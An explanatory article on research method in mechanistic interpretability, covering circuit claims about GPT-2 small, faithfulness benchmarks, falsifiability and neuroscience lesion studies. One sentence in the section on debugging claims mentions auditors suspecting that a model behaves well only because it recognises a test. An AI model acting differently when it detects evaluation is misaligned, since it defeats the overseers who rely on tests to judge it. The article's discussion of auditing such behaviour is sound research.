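# Hypothesis-driven and benchmark-driven research in mechanistic interpretability

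## Two ways to judge a claim about what happens inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. The field exists because nobody writes those computations by hand. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the work to trying to recover readable source code from a compiled program.

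Researchers judge work in mechanistic interpretability in two main ways. They can make a claim about what happens inside a network and run a test that could show the claim is false. Or they can choose a task and a metric and check whether a new method scores higher than the old one. The two approaches often use the same models, sentences and even measurements, but they support different conclusions.

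### From text to a predicted word

Most of this research concerns transformer language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, such a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Much of the detailed early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. After the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and it nearly always does on sentences of this type.

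The model first splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP processes the vector at each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all their contributions. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that its additive form makes transformers unusually convenient to take apart, since a researcher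 can change one contribution and recompute what follows.

At the last position, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John. The logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

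These figures describe behaviour. They leave open how the network arrives at "Mary".

### The basic vocabulary

*Activations* are the numbers that a network computes at an internal point for a given input. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, they change with the input. A *component* is any part that researchers can study or alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a layer. A *feature* is a property of the input or of the model's state, such as "this name has already occurred", that researchers think the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour.

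A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe can tell from the vector at the end of the sentence which name occurred twice, the information is present at that point, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use it. In *ablation*, the researcher changes the computation itself by removing a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average, and measures how the model's answer changes. Activation patching is a related technique in which the replacement comes from a run of the model on a different text.

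A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few directions from a much larger set. Individual neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers hope that each SAE direction will have only one meaning.

### A team with a hypothesis

Suppose two teams study the sentence about Mary and John. The first does *hypothesis-driven research*, which means it states a claim about how a network computes something and runs tests that could refute it. This team claims that certain attention heads find the repeated name and suppress it.

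Wang and colleagues made a claim of this kind as part of a larger circuit for the task. On their account, GPT-2 small identifies the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned the discarding to four heads in layers 7 and 8. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which later re-examined the task, summarises the proposed mechanism: the four heads write a signal at the end of the sentence that steers later heads away from the repeated name, so that they attend to the other name and copy it into the prediction.

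If the four heads do the suppressing, then replacing their signal with one from a sentence in which no name repeats should make the later heads attend more to "John" and less to "Mary". The team can say in advance that it would count against the claim if the later heads still favoured "Mary" as strongly. When Wang and colleagues made the replacement, attention shifted towards "John", as predicted.

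A second prediction can be tested using only the model's outputs. If the model picks its answer by discarding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues inserted a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that "Mary" also occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences. An extra sentence might confuse the model for some unrelated reason, so they also tried a middle sentence that mentioned John instead, and the error rate was 0.4%.

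The replacement experiment is stronger evidence about the four heads because it tests them directly. A model that relies on repetition would have trouble with doubled names whichever heads were responsible, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found those sentences without knowing the circuit.

When both predictions hold, the first team's claim has survived tests it could have failed. In this model, on sentences built from these templates, the four heads carry information that later heads use to avoid the repeated name. The team does not yet know whether other parts of the network do the same job, whether the heads behave this way in ordinary prose, or whether a larger model solves the task similarly. The results also do not rule out a rival explanation that predicts them.

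Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. A failed test is informative because it shows that the researcher needs to revise either the hypothesis or the way the network was divided. Attention heads, for example, may be the wrong unit.

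### A team with a score

The second team does *benchmark-driven research*, which aims to raise a method's score on a fixed task, dataset or metric. The team builds a tool that takes a model and a set of sentences and returns a circuit, and tries to raise the circuit's *faithfulness*, or how closely it matches what the model does.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that includes the name task, define the score for a circuit as

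f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

m measures how far the output favours one candidate answer over another. N is the intact network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If m is 4 for the intact network, 0 for the fully ablated one and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the circuit favours the answer as strongly as the intact network does. The formula has no term for repeated names or suppression, and the team can raise f without forming any opinion about what any individual head does.

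Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, for example, kept an existing method for scoring the connections in a network and changed how to select among them. One of the benchmark's metrics averages a circuit's distance from perfect faithfulness over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. On the name task, their selection method reduced this distance from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 small and from 0.0374 to 0.0370 for Qwen-2.5, but increased it from 0.0658 to 0.0760 for Gemma-2. They chose one of the method's settings, the minimum share of helpful connections in the circuit, separately for each pairing of model and task.

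They also report that their optimiser was much better than the older, greedy procedure at maximising the total importance score of the selected connections, yet faithfulness hardly changed. This result is more instructive than the gains because the importance scores were a proxy for faithfulness, and past a certain point raising them improved it very little.

When the second team succeeds, it knows that its tool selects circuits that reproduce the model's output more closely than the previous tool's do, at least on these tasks and models and with this way of ablating the rest of the network. That result is useful to anyone choosing a tool, but it can depend on the exact metric. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two circuit-finding tools over twelve pairings of model and task. One tool led on the version of faithfulness that rewards strong performance, while the other led by a wide margin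 on the version that rewards resemblance to the full model.

The result does not show which heads suppress "John", or guarantee that the higher-scoring of two circuits is the better account of the network. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that four discovery tools had found on four tasks, including the name task. They measured each circuit's faithfulness and how often it gave the same answer as the intact model on unseen prompts. Depending on the tool, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The second measure also tests outputs with the rest of the network altered, so it cannot certify a mechanism either, but the mismatches show that a higher faithfulness score does not always mean a circuit is closer to what the model does.

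### Exploration, and projects that contain all three

Before either team could start, somebody had to notice that attention heads matter to this sentence. *Exploratory research* looks for something worth explaining before there is a hypothesis to test or a score to raise. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines for experimental computer science, describes the purpose of exploratory research as finding the questions that later, hypothesis-driven work can answer. Such research need not be aimless, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out, and it may use any data at hand. Testing a hypothesis often calls for new data. A researcher who spots a pattern in a hundred sentences and then checks it on the same hundred has tested very little, because those sentences suggested the pattern in the first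 place.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, treats exploration and hypothesis testing as separate stages in *How I think about my research process*. During exploration, the researcher tries to gain information quickly. Hypothesis testing begins once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would show it true or false. In his experience, junior researchers often get stuck because they think they are testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring, and even experienced researchers return to exploration when a hypothesis turns out to be badly posed.

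Wang and colleagues carried out all three activities. They first measured how strongly each head affected the output, without choosing candidates in advance. They then guessed what the influential heads were doing and designed experiments to check the guesses. Finally, they computed a faithfulness score for the assembled circuit.

Other researchers then tested their tools against this circuit. Conmy and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), report that an early automatic tool picked out nine of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on this task, and that all nine were among the 26 in the published circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package that implements several such tools, uses the same comparison to check that they find the right heads, not just a subgraph that scores highly. These comparisons assume that the original hypothesis is correct.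 If the published circuit is wrong or incomplete, they reward a tool for repeating the mistake.

Since one paper can hold all of this, the label on a project settles little, and each result has to be judged on whether it yields a claim that could have turned out false or only improves a number. A benchmark result can do either. The claim that one tool finds more faithful circuits than another can turn out false, and for Gemma-2 it did. To claim that the tool is better at finding the network's real mechanism, researchers also need a reason to believe that the score tracks the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that when researchers leave the target of a claim vague, structure that is no different from a random baseline may score well even on a well-designed metric. Stating a hypothesis doesn't guarantee a testable claim either, since "these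 heads are involved in handling names" would survive almost any experiment the first team could run.

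## What makes a claim about a network's computation falsifiable

In the 1930s, the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would show it to be false. The claim "These heads are involved in handling names" does poorly by this criterion. Popper based the criterion on a logical asymmetry. If a hypothesis H implies a prediction P, a false P shows that H is false, but H may still be false when P is true, because other hypotheses can also imply P.

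In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt proposed strong inference, a method for narrowing down competing hypotheses. As *Fifty years of J R Platt's strong inference* summarises it, a scientist devises alternative hypotheses, then designs and runs an experiment whose outcome will exclude at least one of them. The scientist then divides the surviving hypothesis into narrower ones and repeats the process.

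Suppose one researcher thinks GPT-2 small discards the repeated name, and another thinks it picks the first name in the text. Both expect "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". If the opening becomes "When John and Mary went to the store", the discarding rule still predicts "Mary", but the first-name rule predicts "John". Wang and colleagues used sentences of both kinds, and the model completed nearly all of them correctly, which rules out the first-name rule.

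### Weak and strong hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition. Pictures and striking examples gave researchers a feeling of understanding, and too few of them checked whether a picture showed anything about the network. One of their cases was the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of an input that most affect the output. A map that highlights a cat's ears suggests that the network recognises cats by their ears. But when other researchers reset a network's weights to random values, many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps. Many of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no trained network, so researchers had attributed to the network patterns that came from the method.

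Leavitt and Morcos wrote four versions of a hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input, to show what a better claim looks like. The weakest version is that these neurons are "the foundation" of a network's function. Nobody can refute this because it is unclear what it would mean for them not to be the foundation. A slightly better version is that if selectivity matters, researchers will find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding the neurons would prove little, since a network can contain them without depending on them. For example, researchers found a single neuron in one language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and a later team removed it with minimal effect on how well the model labeled sentiment.

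The third version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version also predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. Ablating neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, as Platt recommended, that the network relies more on information spread over many neurons. If the rival is correct, removing the corresponding direction in activation space should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons.

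Even the strong version leaves open whether networks need selective neurons to learn the task, because ablation only shows the effect of removing a neuron from a network that trained with it. In an earlier study, Leavitt and Morcos tested this by training networks with a penalty on selectivity. They found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance.

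### Which explanations count as mechanistic

A claim can be falsifiable without being about mechanisms. The claim that GPT-2 small will make errors on sentences with three names is easy to test, but it concerns only behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore require a mechanistic explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

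A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the surrounding system of prompts, tools and rules for choosing tokens. This also excludes explanations based on reading the reasoning a chatbot writes before its answer.

An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a counterexample in which someone explains that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it. This explanation includes causes and steps, but it isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. Similarly, an explanation that refers to things that aren't in the network may help people predict the network's behaviour, but it isn't ontic.

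A causal-mechanistic explanation must trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. This rules out mere correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales. It also rules out explanations by purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) and by general law (the rod expanded because metals expand when heated). By this standard, "this head is for avoiding repeated names" is only the start of an explanation. The last condition is falsifiability in Popper's sense, which excludes accounts that would fit whatever the network did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect some of the excluded work to be useful in practice, but they want the term "mechanistic" to keep a specific meaning.

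The ontic condition is the hardest to apply because researchers cannot directly test whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science, that it would be a remarkable coincidence for an explanation to be badly wrong if it correctly predicts the activations at each layer and the representations it describes respond to interventions as expected. But their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), opens with two explanations of the same model that contradicted each other, though both appeared valid. At least one was wrong despite its apparent support, so successful predictions are much weaker evidence when nobody has tested rival explanations.

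The usual faithfulness score compares only outputs, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* only to the extent that the intermediate values it specifies match the model's activations at each layer. This standard makes an explanation easier to refute, because a mismatch at any layer counts against it even when it predicts the model's output correctly.

### How much a claim asserts

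*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several claims that researchers often conflate. The weakest is that information is present in a component. A stronger claim is that the network uses the information, and a stronger one still is that the component has a particular role, such as suppressing a name. A researcher may then claim that several components are organised so that each depends on others in a specified way, and finally that some part of this account stays the same across conditions, such as other tasks, training runs or model sizes.

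Each further claim about a network's computation needs new evidence. Networks can encode grammatical properties that their task does not require, so finding a property with a probe does not show that the network uses it. An ablation that changes the answer shows that a component matters, but the result is usually consistent with several accounts of what the component does. A claim that a computation is invariant has to specify what stays constant. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model scale while the components that carried it out changed.

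They do not intend these steps as a fixed sequence, and a single study may take on only some of them. They also warn that, at every step, the choice of unit (neuron, head, direction) is itself a hypothesis and the results depend partly on how researchers measured them.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts claims differently, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: association, intervention and counterfactual. The paper's running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Here, h stands for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses.

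An association exists if p(y | h) ≠ p(y), which means that the activations h help predict refusal y. At the level of intervention, researchers compare p(y) with p(y | do(h := h′)), where "do" means that they set the activations to h′ and let the rest of the network run. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to trick the model. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether a given change in activations would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt that the model wrongly answered. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher level.

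The two schemes only partly overlap. Presence is a matter of association, but showing use, a role or an organisation takes interventions, so Pearl's levels do not separate those three. The three differ in which rival explanations the interventions must exclude. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* covers this with a separate requirement, identifiability.

Counterfactual claims are usually hard to check because nobody can rerun the past, but researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed and see what happens. A claim can be tested this way only if it specifies the change. For example, "If the model had not noticed the repetition, it would have answered 'John'" cannot be tested until someone says which activations would have differed and which would have stayed fixed.

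### One attention head, five claims

According to Wang and colleagues, four heads make GPT-2 small avoid the repeated name. The table lists a claim about one of these heads at each of Hu and colleagues' levels of strength.

| Strength | Claim | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | At the end of the sentence, the head's output carries information about which name occurred twice. | A probe trained on the head's output identifies the repeated name in new sentences no better than chance. |
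| Used | The model uses this information to choose its answer. | Researchers replace the head's output with its output from a sentence in which the other name repeats, and the difference between the two names' logits does not change. |
| Role | The head works by steering the attention of later heads away from the repeated name. | The same replacement has an equally large effect when researchers hold the later heads' attention fixed. |
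| Organisation | The head gets its information from earlier heads that detect the repetition, and acts through later heads that copy the other name. | The head's output stays the same when researchers remove the earlier heads' signal, or its effect on the answer survives when they block its path to the later heads. |
| Invariant | Every copy of GPT-2 small trained from a new random start contains a head with this role. | A retrained copy performs the task equally well, and no head in it has this role. |

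A test of the head's role needs to distinguish between rival hypotheses. The head might steer the attention of later heads, or it might lower the score of "John" directly through what it adds to the final vector. Both hypotheses predict that replacing the head's output will change the answer, so that result cannot decide between them. When researchers also hold the later heads' attention fixed, the effect should largely disappear if the head works by steering attention, and persist if it acts directly.

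The last row refers to a role rather than a numbered head because a different head may fill that role when the network is retrained. A researcher who did not specify this in advance could count almost any outcome as a success.

### When a prediction fails

Each test in the table relies on assumptions beyond the claim itself. A simple probe, for example, may miss information that the head stores in a form the probe cannot read. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally, early in the twentieth century, that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation. They derive a prediction P from a hypothesis H together with auxiliary assumptions A about their instruments and methods. If P is false, then H or A must be false, but the failed prediction alone does not show which.

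If researchers replace an attention head's output and the logits do not change, the model may not use the head's information, or later components may have compensated for the change, which is called self-repair. Hu and colleagues note that this compensation is usually partial and varies between inputs, and that activation patching results can also depend on the replacement text and the metric.

Researchers can often check the assumption separately, in this case by measuring what the later heads do after the replacement. If some of them change their output in a way that offsets the intervention, self-repair could explain the missing effect. If none do, the missing effect is evidence against the claim that the model uses the head's information.

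Papers can also appear to disagree because their methods differ. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods were too inconsistent for anyone to compare the results.

A passed test can also mislead if the method would have given the same result even if the claim were false. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) urges researchers to ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. They can check this by trying the method on a system whose design they already know. If a patching experiment appears to find name suppression in a network built without it, the same finding in GPT-2 small is weak evidence that the mechanism exists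 there.

The Duhem problem gives researchers a legitimate reason to keep a hypothesis after a failed prediction, but it can also be an excuse. Suppose a head that was claimed to suppress repeated names does not do so in newspaper articles. Its discoverers can reply that they meant the claim to cover only sentences about giving things to people. Narrowing a claim in this way is reasonable if the new version makes predictions of its own, such as which kinds of newspaper sentence should still show the effect, but evasive if it only removes the counterexample. Researchers who write down a claim's scope and a threshold for success before the experiment leave themselves less room for evasion.

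Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the same concern in a formula. Following the physicist David Deutsch, they want explanations to be *hard to vary*, and they score an explanation E as

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E).

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) measures E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. If both terms are in bits, an exception for newspaper articles that takes 30 bits to state but improves the fit by only 10 lowers the score by 20. The formula is hard to use in practice. One suggested measure for k, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation), cannot be calculated in general.

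### Unstated assumptions

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers state the auxiliary assumptions their conclusions need. Someone who uses activation patching to identify a circuit, for instance, assumes that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. If either assumption is false, a large effect may not be evidence for the claimed mechanism.

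One person coded an initial set of ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section setting out the assumptions that would justify inferring a causal claim from a validation metric such as faithfulness, though six discussed them in part. Five papers treated such a metric as support for a causal claim without stating those assumptions, and three more did so with some caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept validation separate from causal claims.

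Two people then coded a sample of 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. By their coding, 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a metric for the missing assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

The larger audit adds less evidence than its size suggests. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they could not find an assumptions section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed: Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted a metric. Lin and Liu warn that the exact counts depend on the coding rules.

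Lin and Liu's standard also differs from Popper's because they want authors to test the assumptions behind an experiment as well as the hypothesis. They recorded no falsifiability test in Wang and colleagues' paper, even though its replacement experiment could have contradicted the claim about the four heads. They propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge that such lists could become boilerplate.

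*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* reports a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers, which found that about half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper describes a patching result as having found "the" circuit. The study cautions that a verb such as "encodes" may be a habit of the field rather than a deliberate causal claim.

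### Claims that someone will use to repair a model

A vague claim does more harm when an engineer plans to change a model based on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falsifiable debugging claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. It also argues that many current claims don't meet these requirements. Intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input and fails on a similar one. Several features may also appear to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose among them.

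A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish illustrates the last problem. Spanish requires a gender, and the model chooses the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose that a particular neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession and has a bias. Or it might respond to men, in which case it legitimately supplies the gender that the grammar requires. Both readings fit every training example equally well.

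Testing the neuron on sentences about a male nurse or a female doctor would distinguish the two readings. An engineer who skipped that test and removed the neuron to correct the supposed bias might damage the model's ability to mark gender correctly.

Some researchers respond to such problems by using interpretability tools only to suggest hypotheses, which they then check by other means. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that auditors often have a hypothesis already. For example, an auditor may suspect that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, and need a tool that can help show whether this is correct. According to the paper, generating hypotheses is more useful for other work, such as scanning large numbers of transcripts for unusual behaviour.

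## How biologists establish mechanisms by intervening

Biologists destroyed, silenced and stimulated parts of living systems long before interpretability researchers began ablating attention heads. The biological work shows which conclusions such experiments support, and several ways a correct result can lead to a wrong explanation.

### What counts as a mechanism

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end. Entities are things such as neurons and proteins, and activities are what they do. A list of the entities alone would leave out how each step in a mechanism produces the next. One of their examples is how the ending of a nerve cell becomes electrically active. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative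 relative to the outside. An arriving change in voltage repels a positively charged spiral in a membrane protein. The spiral turns and opens a pore, letting in sodium ions that make the inside more positive.

Biologists who give an account of the form A → B → C must be able to say which activity each arrow stands for. Machamer and colleagues call an account with missing arrows or unknown parts a *sketch*. Filling the gaps with parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon gives a "how-possibly" account. A "how-actually" account describes the parts and activities that do produce it, and showing that they do takes further evidence.

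The discovery of how cells make proteins went through these stages. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram that included the energy source and where in the cell proteins are made, but it had no component that put amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. James Watson's 1954 diagram filled that gap by adapting an idea from the physicist George Gamow. Watson proposed that RNA has holes whose shapes depend on the surrounding bases, and that each amino acid drops into the hole that fits it.

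This account supplied the missing step and agreed with the evidence that RNA was involved. But most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, and researchers found that ribosomal RNA was very similar across species whose DNA differed greatly. Its holes were therefore unlikely to vary enough to order the amino acids of different proteins. The order turned out to depend on messenger RNA, a copy of the DNA sequence, and on transfer RNAs, which deliver the amino acids and pair with messenger RNA through hydrogen bonds.

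Machamer and colleagues point out that the holes made protein synthesis intelligible even though the account was wrong. Similarly, a circuit diagram that gives every attention head a sensible role can make sense and still be wrong.

### Causes as handles

The philosopher James Woodward argued in a 2003 book that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand does not change the weather. The intervention must also affect Y only through X. If pushing the needle also lowered the air pressure, a storm afterwards would not show that the needle had caused it.

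In 2007 Carl Craver used this account to propose a test, *mutual manipulability*, for whether a part of a system belongs to a mechanism. A part passes if researchers can change the system's behaviour by changing the part, and can also change the part's activity by changing the behaviour. Researchers can damage or stimulate the part and measure the behaviour, which is a bottom-up experiment, or have an animal perform a task while they record from the part, which is a top-down one. Rats with a damaged hippocampus have trouble finding their way through a maze. When a healthy rat moves through one, individual cells in its hippocampus fire at particular places.

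Each half of the test excludes something that the other half would accept. Stopping a person's heart would prevent them from completing the word "ele...", but completing words does not noticeably change the heartbeat. The faint voltages that electrodes pick up on the scalp change when the person does the task, but cancelling them there would not affect the person's performance.

Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the top-down half cannot be an intervention in Woodward's sense. A rat's navigation consists partly of what its hippocampus does, and any change to the whole is already a change to some of its parts, so nobody can change the navigation first and then see whether the hippocampus changes. The intervention always affects the part by a route that bypasses the whole, which Woodward's definition forbids.

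Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that top-down experiments intervene on the input to a behaviour, not on the behaviour as a whole. The researcher puts a rat in a maze, for example, and records what happens inside the rat. A part is relevant if it lies on a causal path from the input to the behaviour. This answers the objection, but it replaces a special test for parts and wholes with two ordinary causal experiments, one testing whether the input affects the part and the other whether the part affects the output.

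Researchers can run both experiments on a neural network. They change the input text and measure an attention head's output, then replace that output and measure the model's answer. If both measurements change, the head is on the path from the text to the answer, but the experiments don't establish what it does there.

### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

In bottom-up experiments, biologists often call a part necessary for a behaviour if removing or silencing the part makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if stimulating the part makes the behaviour appear.

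Calling a part "necessary" or cells "sufficient" for a behaviour overstates what these experiments show. A part is necessary if the behaviour cannot occur without it, but a damage experiment shows only that the behaviour did not occur in the tested animals soon after a particular kind of damage. Stimulated cells produce the behaviour through the rest of the brain and body, so they are sufficient only if everything they act on is intact. Stimulation also does not show that the animal normally uses those cells to start the behaviour.

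*Methods matter*, a review of permanent and reversible ways of disabling brain areas, describes a case in which tests of sufficiency and necessity give different results. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuitry that moves the eyes. Stimulating either area evokes a rapid eye movement, so each looks sufficient. Destroying either one causes only a passing deficit, so neither looks necessary. But destroying both causes a lasting deficit, which shows that the animal needs at least one of them, and no experiment on a single area could have shown this.

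### Silencing against permanent damage

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in two species that temporarily silencing a part of the brain harmed a skill more than destroying that part did. If the part contributed to the skill, destroying it should have done at least as much harm.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat learned to do this with its own precise paw movements. Earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, into a small part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, and the rats' performance dropped sharply. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats. Ten days after the operation, with no practice in between, it performed as well as before.

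To find out why, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are better mapped. An adult male sings a single learned song, and a brain area called HVC is thought to generate its timing. HVC receives excitatory input from another area, Nif. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds, which sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. Those birds were singing again within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like a young bird's babbling, with syllable lengths similar to those of birds without an HVC. To check whether the drug had disrupted the song by leaking into HVC, the researchers also injected it just above Nif, closer to HVC. Those injections had no effect on the song.

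The researchers explained the discrepancy by recording from HVC. They damaged Nif on one side in eleven birds while recording, and in four of them destroyed more than 80% of it. In these four, HVC's resting activity fell sharply at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs after the damage were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and by the third, HVC's activity during song differed from its old pattern by no more than the normal drift in the recordings.

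Otchy and colleagues concluded that HVC can produce the song without Nif but is disrupted when it suddenly loses Nif's input. A simulation in which HVC's neurons gradually adjusted their own excitability reproduced the recovery and predicted that songs would at first run slowly and stop early, as they did in the birds. They acknowledge that other processes could also explain the recovery. They call a brain area *permissive* for a behaviour, as Nif is for song, if the behaviour acutely depends on the area's activity but takes no essential information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the system cannot get elsewhere.

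Silencing Nif did change the song, so the causal claim was correct. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that Nif computes part of the song.

Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, ran a stricter test of HVC's independence. Another input might have compensated for the loss of Nif, so they destroyed Nif and two more of HVC's input areas in the same birds, along with a fourth area in a related circuit. The song worsened briefly and then recovered.

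Trusel and colleagues also found that an earlier stimulation result had probably misled people. Electrical stimulation of Uva, a part of the thalamus that projects to HVC, was known to cut songs off at the boundaries between syllables, which suggested that Uva signals HVC to move on to the next syllable. When they used light to excite only the Uva neurons that project to HVC, it had no effect in about 99% of trials. When they excited Uva together with the surrounding thalamus, the song stopped in about 91%. The birds also stopped moving and blinked, even when they were not singing, as if they had seen something startling. The electrical stimulation had probably interrupted the song by distracting the bird.

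Permanent damage can also mislead researchers, because an animal tested long after an injury shows what the brain can do without a part, which may differ from what the part used to do. Otchy and colleagues guarded against this by giving their animals no chance to relearn the skill. Even a perfect recovery does not mean that the old mechanism has returned. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes an experiment in which researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The song was disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the original, but some of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

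### One hemisphere or two

When two parts can compensate for each other, researchers learn more by disabling them separately and then together. Hu and colleagues use the example of a 2016 experiment by Nuo Li and others, in which a mouse had to remember for a second or two whether to lick left or right. During the wait, neurons in both hemispheres of a premotor area called ALM encoded the coming choice. Each hemisphere might have maintained this activity on its own, or the two might have depended on each other.

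When the researchers briefly silenced ALM in one hemisphere, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the pattern did not return before the wait ended. Cutting the fibres between the hemispheres showed that each could maintain the planning activity alone, while the connection let one restore it in the other. Someone who silenced ALM in only one hemisphere and measured only the licking might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

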